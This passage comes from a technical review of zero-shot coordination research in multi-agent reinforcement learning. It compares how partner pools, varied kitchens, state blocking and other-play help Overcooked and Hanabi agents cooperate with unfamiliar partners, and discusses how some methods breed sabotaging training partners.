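| (A, C) and (B, E) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| (A, D) and (B, E) | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 1.9 + λ |

The pool with D scores higher whenever λ is greater than 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the value Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, it scores 2.15 and the other pool scores 2. Yet D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so no player trying to earn points would choose D.

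The switch also gives a cooperator nothing new to learn, even though it raises the measured diversity. A is the best response to both C and D, so both pools require the same two responses.

### Hiding who the partner is

CoMeDi tries to prevent sabotage by making self-play and cross-play hard to tell apart. It trains partners one at a time. A new partner p maximizes

J(p, p) − α J(p, p\*) + β M(p, p\*)

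where p\* is the earlier partner most compatible with p, and M is the return from a third kind of game, called mixed-play. A mixed-play game starts with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, which the training algorithm discards. At a random moment, and without any signal to the players, the game becomes pure self-play, and the algorithm trains p to do well from there. In the Overcooked example, an untouched plate may now come before a stretch in which p earns credit for serving soup. A cook who stops working at the sight of it would lose that credit.

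The weight β has to be chosen with some care. Sarkar and colleagues show this in a game where two players move along a line of five squares and score by landing on the same one. A player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. They trained one partner in self-play and then a second to be different from it:

| β | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Perfect cross-play games |
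|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the second partner sabotaged some games and played imperfectly even with a copy of itself. With β = 1, it often played exactly like the first partner. Only β = 0.5 produced a partner that was both different and fully competent. That partner also did well with a scripted player that preferred moving left, with which the first partner did poorly.

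Sarkar and colleagues then built partner pools for Overcooked and trained a cooperator on each. Each cooperator learned to play well with itself while imitating every partner in its pool. In Coordination Ring, 25 people played with four agents. The average scores were 3.68 for the CoMeDi cooperator, 2.48 for one whose pool lacked mixed-play, 2.24 for one with a statistically diverse pool, and 2.08 for a self-play agent. CoMeDi's lead over each of the others was significant (p < 0.001). Its score was also higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

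To see whether people used different conventions, the researchers trained a classifier to match situations from these games to the eight conventions in the pool. It assigned 2,349 of 5,000 situations to one convention with more than 50% probability, and half of those belonged to the convention that ordinary self-play had found. Twenty of the 25 people followed that convention most often, three followed a second and two a third. Most people resembled the self-play partner, but the self-play agent still did worst. Part of CoMeDi's advantage may therefore come from coping with small departures from a familiar convention, as Sarkar and colleagues also suggest.

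Mixed-play greatly reduces sabotage but doesn't eliminate it. In the test with the boundary, Loo and colleagues found a sabotage rate of 9% for CoMeDi. They reduced it to about 1% by using a simulator to start self-play from every situation that had come up in cross-play. CoMeDi switches to self-play at only one random point per game, so it covers fewer of these situations. CoMeDi also requires a lot of computation, because the number of games in each round of training grows with the pool. The simulated version avoids much of this computation but needs an accurate model of the game. Where none was available, Loo and colleagues trained a network to predict what would happen next.

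Cui and colleagues developed a different solution for Hanabi, called ADVERSITY, which trains a new agent to be incompatible with an existing one. At every turn, the algorithm randomly chooses either the existing agent or a copy of the new agent as the new agent's partner. It then redeals the hidden cards so that they fit everything the new agent has seen and how the chosen partner would have played so far. The new agent picks an action, the partner responds, and the reward counts negatively if the partner is the existing agent. The algorithm then discards the redealt cards and continues the real game.

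As a result, the new agent can't use earlier moves to identify its partner, because either partner might come next after any history. If it plays a card that can't fit, it loses reward whenever the next partner is its own copy. To lower only the return it gets with the existing agent, it has to give hints and other actions a different meaning. To keep these meanings from becoming arbitrary private codes, ADVERSITY builds on another training method, off-belief learning.

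The method works only in games where players take turns, see each other's actions and have some hidden information. Sarkar and colleagues point out that it would not work in the ordinary version of Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, so there is no hidden information to resample.

The payoff table shows a limit that CoMeDi and ADVERSITY share. In a game with one move, players have no history from which to identify their partner, so hiding the partner's identity changes nothing. Mixed-play is then the same as self-play, so it only adds to the weight on self-play. Training still favors D whenever the weight on cross-play is more than a tenth of the total weight on self-play.

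### Ruling out moves that no partner could justify

Lauffer and colleagues instead require a partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible teammate, though the partner can still try to lower cross-play. In the payoff table, C is the best response to A, and E is the best response to B. D is never a best response, so the constraint excludes it and only the sensible pool remains.

Rational Policy Gradient trains partners under this constraint. Each partner gets a private training companion, called a manipulator. The partner is trained only to maximize its reward with its manipulator, so nothing directly rewards it for sabotage. The manipulator is trained on the diversity objective. It calculates how its behaviour would change the partner's next learning step, and adjusts that behaviour so that the partner learns something incompatible with the rest of the pool. After training,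 the researchers discard the manipulators.

In one test, two players collect red or green coins and score if they meet with coins of the same colour. Rational Policy Gradient's manipulators led one partner to prefer red and the other green. When these partners played together, they first collected different colours, then adjusted to the mismatch and earned a partial reward. CoMeDi partners earned nothing in cross-play. When the researchers added a square that took points from both players, CoMeDi partners used it to push the cross-play score below zero, while Rational Policy Gradient partners avoided it.

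Results from Overcooked's Cramped Room raise doubts about earlier measurements of diversity. Two CoMeDi partners averaged 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play, and plain cross-play minimization gave 240 and 1.25. In the recordings, the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not serve any soup, which makes these gaps weak evidence of very different conventions. Partners trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity, and that low cross-play there is a sign of sabotage.

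Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They trained an opponent to find weaknesses in a fixed self-play agent in the same kitchen, again under the constraint. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the opponent learned to move anticlockwise. The pair scored 4.6, compared with 240 for the agent in self-play. Two sensible ways of moving can therefore clash badly in Cramped Room if neither player gives way. The pool members' cross-play score of 240 may also be partly due to practice, because the method has them play a small share of their training games with each other. That score shows that good partners in this kitchen can be compatible, but not that they always are.

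A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores can therefore reflect either diversity or sabotage, and someone has to look at the games to tell which. For example, Loo and colleagues report partners that served 10.2 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play in Cramped Room, and they interpret gaps of this kind as diversity. The scores alone can't rule out that the partners were blocking dispensers, although Loo and colleagues' method produced little sabotage in the landmark game.

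The constraint can also let saboteurs through when a game lasts more than one move. Suppose two partners both insist on the opening with the plate and stop working if it fails. Each is a best response to the other, because together they always complete the opening and never carry out the threat, so both satisfy the constraint. Practice with other pool members may discourage such behaviour, but Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that training ends in rational strategies. In their experiments, the method also took about three times as long as plain cross-play minimization, which took about twice as long as self-play.

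### Should a cooperator prepare for saboteurs?

Rahman and colleagues argue that a method for generating partners should not rule out saboteurs, because real teammates may behave that way. But Cui and colleagues think adapting to such partners is not worthwhile, because they are just playing badly on purpose, not playing in a new way.

The disagreement affects the size of the minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. In the meeting game with two landmarks, two policies are enough if every partner heads for one landmark or the other. If some partners cooperate only after a secret opening, each possible opening adds a response to the set. In a cooking game with a hundred possible openings, the set could contain a hundred policies that make soup the same way and differ only in how they begin.

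Whether a cooperator can use those responses depends on how the saboteur behaves. If the partner visibly puts down a plate and waits, the cooperator can learn to pick it up. But if the partner expects an unprompted signal and gives up for good when none comes, the cooperator has to guess before it has any information. Loftin and Oliehoek's unforgiving partners pose the same problem. Rahman and colleagues note that a cooperator would have to stumble on the right sequence of actions to earn any reward.

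Their method, L-BRDiv, tries to find as much of the minimum coverage set as a pool of K partners allows. It maximizes the total return of the matched pairs,

Σₖ J(cₖ, qₖ)

on the condition that, for all j ≠ k,

J(cⱼ, qₖ) + τ ≤ J(cₖ, qₖ) and J(cₖ, qⱼ) + τ ≤ J(cₖ, qₖ)

where τ is a small positive margin. Each matched pair has to beat every mixed pair involving one of its members by at least τ. The algorithm attaches an adjustable weight to each condition. The weight rises while the policies violate the condition and falls towards zero once they satisfy it.

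Rahman and colleagues designed this to solve a different problem with cross-play minimization, which is that it can miss useful conventions that happen to be partly compatible. In one of their games, two players each walk to one of four corners and receive these rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

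A complete pool has one partner for each corner. Its self-play returns add up to 36 and its cross-play returns to 48, so an objective that subtracts α times the total cross-play return scores it 36 − 48α. A pool with two partners for A and two for B scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α, even though it has no partner for C or D. BRDiv also scores the incomplete pool higher, at 40 + 160α compared with 36 + 120α for the complete pool.

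The result for LIPO depends on the penalty summing cross-play with all the other partners, as Rahman and colleagues do. If the penalty counts only the most compatible partner, as in Loo and colleagues' formula, the complete pool beats this incomplete one when λ exceeds 1/8.

L-BRDiv rejects the incomplete pool because a duplicate can't outscore the partner it copies by the required margin, τ. It was the only method in the experiment to find all four corners. In Level-Based Foraging, where players could collect three items in six orders, it found five orders in three runs and four in the remaining run, more than BRDiv or LIPO.

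The conditions also remove the reason for sabotage in Lauffer and colleagues' payoff table. The pairs (A, C) and (B, E) satisfy them for any margin up to 1. Lowering cross-play returns further doesn't improve the objective, so switching from C to D would only reduce the total from 2 to 1.9. But if K is larger than the number of real conventions, the partners can meet the conditions only by creating artificial differences, and sabotage is one way to do that. L-BRDiv also gives no incentive to remove sabotage that doesn't lower self-play returns.

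The experiments don't test whether preparing for saboteurs helps. The test partners were simple scripts, such as players who always walked to the nearest corner, and none required a secret opening. In the repeated matrix game, Rahman and colleagues hid all information about the teammate so that sabotage could not develop. They also list discouraging saboteurs as future work, so their objection is narrower than it first seems. L-BRDiv and CoMeDi are both still in use, and Jing and colleagues drew on them for their 2026 benchmark.

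### Searching for difficult partners within plausible play

Sabotage is also a problem for methods that look for the cooperator's weaknesses during training, because the easiest way for a partner to make the team fail is to refuse to work. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting the search to plausible partners. Its method, GOAT, first trains a generative model, a network that learns to imitate partners from recorded games. The model represents a way of playing as 16 numbers and, given a set of these numbers, produces the actions of a matching partner.

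GOAT then freezes the model and trains a second network, the adversary, to choose the 16 numbers. The adversary can select a clockwise cook or an anticlockwise one if the model has learned both, but it can't alter the model to create a cook who blocks the dispenser. Limits on the numbers also prevent it from straying far from the range the model knows. The adversary looks for the partner p with the highest regret,

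R(p, c) = J(p, p) − J(p, c)

where c is the cooperator. The cooperator trains with the chosen partner at the same time, which lowers the regret and sends the adversary looking elsewhere.

Maximizing regret steers the adversary away from useless partners. A partner that stands still all game scores nothing even with a copy of itself, so choosing it produces no regret. To test whether this matters, Chaudhary and colleagues trained another adversary only to minimize J(p, c). It mostly kept choosing partners from one small region of the model, including one that stood in a corner, while the full method moved through several regions during training. The cooperator trained against this second adversary did worse with a human proxy than the one trained with the full method.

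However, regret would not stop a saboteur that works well with its own copy, because such a partner has very high regret, just as it scores well under LIPO. The protection comes from the frozen model, so it depends on the recorded games used to train that model. For Overcooked, Chaudhary and colleagues used games between Maximum Entropy partners, which had no incentive to lower cross-play scores. A model trained on cross-play between LIPO partners could learn to imitate their sabotage.

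The researchers recruited 40 people online to play with GOAT and five other agents in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of Maximum Entropy training or the best earlier method, GAMMA, which draws partners at random from the same kind of model. In Multi-Strategy Counter, where teams can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA and, according to the paper, significantly higher than all five other agents. Some of the p-values are implausibly small for a study of this size, one below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The analysis may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the p-values.

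Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that Counter Circuit left little room for improvement because the best agents already scored close to the maximum. The advantage in the other kitchen is consistent with the idea that searching for weaknesses helps most when teams have several possible strategies. But the adversary can only search among strategies the model has learned, and the researchers note that the method depends heavily on having enough varied data to train the model.

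## Is it varied partners that help, or varied situations?

A cooperator trained with a pool meets partners with different habits, and those partners also lead it into situations that it would never reach with a copy of itself. Either difference could explain why it does better with strangers. If the situations matter most, developers could vary the starting positions or kitchen layouts instead of using a pool.

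Which helps more seems to depend on the game. In the original Overcooked kitchens, training in a wider range of situations recovers much of the performance that self-play agents lose with strangers, but it recovers far less in kitchens where the cooks have to agree on what a signal means.

### Failure without a clash of conventions

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *OvercookedV2* that the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online stopped making progress in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, if a human partner left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. They failed because the plates made the kitchen look different from how it had looked in training. The agents could still carry out every step of the recipe, and the person was not following a different convention.

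A small game isolates this kind of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, and Bob has to guess the animal from a row of 2N light bulbs, numbered from 0. If Alice presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Whichever button Alice prefers, Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each an Alice and a Bob, in self-play. Each pair succeeded together, but pairs failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every other Alice, because the random Alice lit all the bulbs, even though she had no convention to teach him.

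### Self-play from strangers' positions

To test the same explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each of the original kitchens. Before each of ten rounds of training, every agent played with every other, and the researchers saved every tenth state of these games. Each agent then trained in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. The agents had to carry on from positions that two strangers had created, but they never learned with a stranger. A second group of ten agents had the same amount of ordinary self-play training. The average scores were:

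| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Saved states: self-play | Saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap to close. In the other three, cross-play scores rose sharply, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations and that the original kitchens are therefore a poor test of coordination.

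That conclusion fits Forced Coordination best, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, partly because the self-play score rose too. The test was also easier than playing with real strangers. The agents that supplied the saved states later served as test partners, so each agent had practised in the situations these partners tend to create. Sharing the saved states may also have led the ten agents to develop similar habits. For example, a game saved while both cooks were moving clockwise is easiest to continue clockwise.

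### Kitchens with hidden information

In the original kitchens both cooks see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other. In Overcooked V2, Gessler and colleagues limited each cook's view to two squares in every direction, randomized the starting positions, and added a second ingredient and a sign showing which soup to make. In the new kitchens only one cook can see the sign. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so guessing between two recipes earns nothing on average.

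The kitchens differ in how the cook who knows the recipe can pass it on:

- In Grounded Coordination, the cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the partner. Chirra and colleagues give the price as 5 points per press.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no button, but the game signals when a delivery was correct, so the cooks can work out a code by trial and error.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor a delivery signal. The cook can put the first ingredient in the pot, and the partner can infer the recipe from it.

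Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods with ten seeds each. Besides self-play and self-play from saved states, they used Fictitious Co-Play and other-play, which here swapped the labels of the two ingredients at random for each cook during training. Each cell gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Saved states | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
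|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | ≈180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

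(The approximate figure is the cross-play score plus the published gap of 140.)

Recordings show how the negative scores came about. Self-play agents used private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner from another run, they either stalled or delivered one wrong soup after another.

Saved states helped most in Demo Cook Simple, where they tripled the cross-play score. An onion in the pot is evidence of onion soup no matter who put it there, so a cook with enough experience can interpret it without any prior agreement. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the same kitchen to test whether agents can communicate through their behaviour alone.

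In the Grounded Coordination and Test-Time kitchens, agents trained from saved states still averaged −25 in cross-play. One reason may be that the network's memory is empty at the start of each game. A saved state records where everything is but not what the previous players had signalled to each other. The agent then plays with a copy of itself that shares its signalling conventions, so it gets no practice in learning a stranger's conventions.

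Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive cross-play score in all six kitchens, and it averaged 20 in the same four, the value of one soup. A team that delivers nothing scores 0, so some of Fictitious Co-Play's advantage may come from making fewer wrong deliveries. Gessler and colleagues caution that its pool, three checkpoints from each of eight self-play runs, is relatively small and that a larger one might help. They also suggest that its self-play scores were low because the cooperator had never trained with a copy of itself. The results are therefore weak evidence against partner diversity in general.

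### One agent in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the task itself in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains a single agent in self-play across a huge number of generated environments, with no pool of partners.

Jha and colleagues first tested training on varied situations in a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players. In one training run, the agents may learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, and in another they may learn the reverse. The researchers trained self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents on this fixed grid. They trained their own agent on grids with randomly placed green squares and starting positions,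 and never on the fixed one.

In tests on the fixed grid with partners from other runs, the Cross-Environment agent scored 0.931 on a normalized scale. A player who responded perfectly to either convention would score 0.955. Fictitious Co-Play did worse, although it had trained on that grid, and self-play did worse still. A likely reason is that a memorized route is useless when the squares keep moving, so the agent has to learn to react to where the squares and its partner are.

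The advantage was smaller in a version with a second pair of squares, where players could score on either the green or the pink pair. This raised the number of equally good solutions from two to four. On the fixed grid with new partners, the Cross-Environment agent scored 0.40, the population method 0.25, and self-play 0.08. Varied grids still helped, but left much of the problem of choosing between solutions unsolved.

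For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the cooks can complete the recipe. They excluded the original five from training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

In cross-play averaged over the original kitchens, the Cross-Environment agent did better than agents trained in each kitchen with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. But those kitchens were not entirely new to it, because its training kitchens had the same walls. On 100 additional generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored 0.

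High cross-play scores could also mean that every run had picked up the same habit, such as always moving clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different methods. They then calculated how a population would change if players switched to whichever method scored best with the others. The population moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation, or a version of it with extra training in the test kitchen.

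Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring. Teams with the Cross-Environment agent scored significantly more than teams with Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), but less than teams with E3T, which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. People still rated the Cross-Environment agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and collided with it less often than with any other agent. They suggest that an agent may lose points by adapting to a person with a poor strategy.

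In one experiment, adding varied partners to varied kitchens made cross-play worse. An agent trained across kitchens with E3T's partly random partners averaged 28 in cross-play in the original kitchens, compared with 131 for varied kitchens alone. It had earned only half as much reward in training, so the researchers suspect that the combination needs a larger network and more time.

### Blocked states that produce different partners

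Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, use altered situations to create varied partners. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, penalizes a partner for coming close to a chosen state of the game. In Overcooked this could be a position on the partner's usual route, so that it has to find another way to do the job. The partner's reward at each step is

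r̃ = r − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the state the game has just reached, and the sum runs over the penalized states s̃. The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

One network plays all the partners. It receives the penalized states as an extra input and trains in self-play. The cooperator trains alongside it on the ordinary game and reward, but isn't given the penalized states. It plays half its games with these partners and half with a copy of itself.

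Blocking a state that the recipe requires, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The algorithm therefore estimates how much each block would cost,

ΔV(s̃) = V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀, s̃)

where V is the expected return from the starting state s₀ in the ordinary game and Ṽ is the expected return when s̃ carries a penalty. It then chooses states with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). At first β is 0, so all states are equally likely. As β rises to 1, costly blocks become rarer.

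Kang and colleagues describe each set of penalized states as a virtual environment. But the cooperator's own kitchen never changes, so in practice the method produces diverse partners.

They tested it first in a game where four players start in the centre of a grid and must spread out to four destinations. The players can divide the destinations in 24 ways. Several methods scored between 940 and 990 in self-play, but in cross-play the best of the earlier methods, Fictitious Co-Play, got only 236. State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. In Overcooked, the cross-play scores were:

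| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Cross-Environment Cooperation scored below Fictitious Co-Play in three of these four kitchens, whereas Jha and colleagues found that it scored higher on average. The self-play scores also differ from earlier ones. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents averaged 10 in cross-play here but 138 in the experiments of Gessler and colleagues, who used the same learning algorithm with a different network and a shorter training run. How badly self-play fails depends a good deal on such details.

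Removing the blocked partners in Counter Circuit cut the cross-play score from 168 to 38, about the level of plain self-play. Removing the games with a copy cut it to 69. The blocked partners were clearly essential, but a partner that takes a detour also creates new situations, so their importance fits both explanations. Part of the method's lead may also come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues chose α and the number of penalized states separately for each kitchen, while E3T used the same share of random actions in all of them.

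Forty people each played one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens. State-Blocked Coordination earned the highest scores in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup and the highest ratings for coordination.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, report that agents struggle when both the partner and the kitchen are new. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, address this case with Cross-Environment Co-Play. This method trains several self-play agents across generated kitchens, then freezes them along with checkpoints from early, middle and late in their training. A cooperator then trains with these frozen partners, also across generated kitchens.

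Zhang and colleagues began with a foraging game in which two players earn a reward by reaching the same one of two goals and staying there. They tested each method with familiar and new partners, and with familiar and new goal positions. Every method did well when both the partner and the positions were familiar. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goal positions were new. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions, but its score dropped with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, it earned about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

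This is the most direct evidence that varied environments alone do not stop agents from forming conventions. By contrast, Jha and colleagues reported a near-perfect score on their grid with two green squares, even though both games offer two basic ways to succeed. The games differ in whether the players must meet or separate, but neither experiment tests whether that explains the different results.

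In Overcooked, Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, which it had not trained in. It also beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in 100 other generated kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen failed. It again scored highest when paired with human proxies.

The greater variety in kitchens and partners makes learning harder, so Zhang and colleagues gave the cooperator an additional task. At each step, its network has to predict the next state of the game from its memory z and its own action a. The prediction error is

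L = −log P(s′ | z, a)

and training maximizes the return minus λL, where λ is a weight. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network can predict it well only if its memory contains information about the partner. Cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed this task.

Zhang and colleagues also checked what the cooperator's memory contained. A simple classifier could predict from it whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. In the same test on a Cross-Environment Cooperation agent, accuracy did not improve. The cooperator also used this information. In one Coordination Ring position, it held an onion while the upper pot needed one more and the right-hand pot needed two. With a well-trained partner, it tended to use the right-hand pot, which was closer, apparently leaving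 the partner to add the last onion to the upper pot. With a less-trained partner, it tended to complete the upper pot's soup itself. They note that the memory reflects a partner's general skill, not its specific intentions.

Seventy-three people then played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, one game of 200 steps with each of six agents in random order. Teams with Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly more than teams with any of the other five: Cross-Environment Cooperation, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also found Cross-Environment Co-Play more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation when paired with people in the study by Jha and colleagues.

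Cross-Environment Co-Play's advantage over Fictitious Co-Play probably does not come from a more varied pool. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Averaged over the original kitchens, disagreement was 0.30 for their own pool, 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for Maximum Entropy and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The advantage over Cross-Environment Cooperation is harder to interpret because Cross-Environment Co-Play adds both a partner pool and the prediction task, and the human study included no agent with only one of them.

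### When varied partners make no difference

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) had earlier varied environments and partners separately to measure the effect of each. They used four games: Overcooked, a game of harvesting apples that grow back only if players leave some unpicked, a traffic game in which eight players must avoid collisions, and Capture the Flag, played by two teams of two.

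They first trained single agents in self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, which are different maps of the same game, and tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, the performance gap between familiar and new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, and was close to zero at about 1,000. Performance on the familiar levels sometimes fell slightly. In Overcooked, an agent did better on new levels if it had trained on many levels, and also if its partner had.

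In the second experiment, they trained populations of one to eight agents (up to 16 in Capture the Flag) on a single level. They measured variety as the probability that two randomly chosen members would take different actions in the same state. Larger populations were more varied in every game, but this improved performance only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, where going from one agent to two brought the largest gain and further increases helped less and less. In the apple and traffic games, agents from populations of eight did no better than agents trained in self-play.

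McKee and colleagues matched the levels across population sizes, so differences between levels cannot explain these results. But they varied the levels only when training single agents, and varied the populations only when training on single levels, so the study cannot show how the two kinds of variety interact. The members of each population also learned together, whereas later methods use frozen partners.

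Results probably differ between games because co-players matter more in some than in others. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, measured how strongly agents influence each other in a given scenario and found that this predicts how much varied co-players help.

### What a clean test would hold constant

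A cleaner experiment would train four kinds of agent in the same kitchen, combining two choices of partner (a copy of the agent or a pool of partners) with two choices of starting position (the usual ones or a wide range). All four would need the same network, prediction task (if any), amount of tuning and total number of training steps, including those spent making the pool. The test partners should come from separate runs that supplied neither pool members nor starting positions.

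Situations are the hardest thing to hold constant, because a different partner immediately changes what happens next. Researchers could save states from a cooperator's games with its pool of partners, then have a second agent practise from the same states with a copy of itself. If these games are short, the two agents will encounter similar situations, and the researchers can check how far they overlap. If the second agent does as well with strangers as the cooperator, the situations were enough. If it does worse, the partners' behaviour must have taught the cooperator something more.

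If the agents have memory, the second agent should also receive the record of each saved game up to the point where it takes over, including the partner's actions. Otherwise it could not learn from the partner's earlier signals, and the comparison would unfairly favour the pool. The experiment should also cover both Demo Cook and Test-Time kitchens, since saved states helped far more in Demo Cook Simple than in either Test-Time kitchen.

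## Can agents be trained to avoid arbitrary conventions instead?

Training with a pool of partners prepares an agent only for the conventions those partners use. Another line of research tries to make this preparation unnecessary. If a training method always produces the same policy, and nothing in that policy is arbitrary, designers who use the method separately will end up with compatible agents. This suits zero-shot coordination as originally defined, where designers can agree only on a training method.

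### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play together with the definition of zero-shot coordination. As in self-play, the policy trains with a copy of itself, but in every game the algorithm relabels the copy's actions and observations using a randomly chosen symmetry φ. Training maximizes

J_OP(p) = average over φ of J(p, φ(p))

In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the nine 1-point levers. If a policy always pulls the same 1-point lever, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The two match one time in nine, so the policy's expected other-play return is 1/9, or about 0.11. No symmetry moves the 0.9-point lever, so a policy that always pulls it earns 0.9 with every relabelled copy.

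Hu and colleagues also give a more general justification for other-play. Because relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their return, they prove that J_OP(p) equals the average return of two players who each independently pick a relabelled version of p at random. Two designers who share no labels for the game's actions are in this position, since neither has a reason to prefer one version to another. If one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too.

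When agents train on Hanabi, the card colours are randomly swapped at the start of each game, separately for each player, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other. The partner then sees a "red" hint as a different colour from game to game, so the network can't learn that red in particular means "discard your first card".

Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, the self-play method whose agents had failed so badly with each other, and to the version that also learns to predict whether cards are playable. They trained twelve agents with each method:

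| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores with almost no loss in self-play. Card prediction alone helped slightly more, although it doesn't use the game's symmetries, and combining the two worked best.

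Recolouring can't remove every arbitrary convention. It prevents a policy from giving red a special meaning, but not from giving all colour hints the same strange meaning. For example, one other-play agent used any colour hint to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but agents with more complex networks developed different strategies and scored lower.

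Other-play can also leave more than one best policy. In the two-round lever game that Treutlein and colleagues described, repeating a successful choice and switching levers after a success are equally good rules, and relabelling the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other.

The developer also has to know the symmetries in advance. They are obvious in Hanabi but may be hard to find in other games. Forkel and colleagues mention an algorithm that learns symmetries, but the ones it learns are approximate, and it may not find them all.

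### Other-play with human partners

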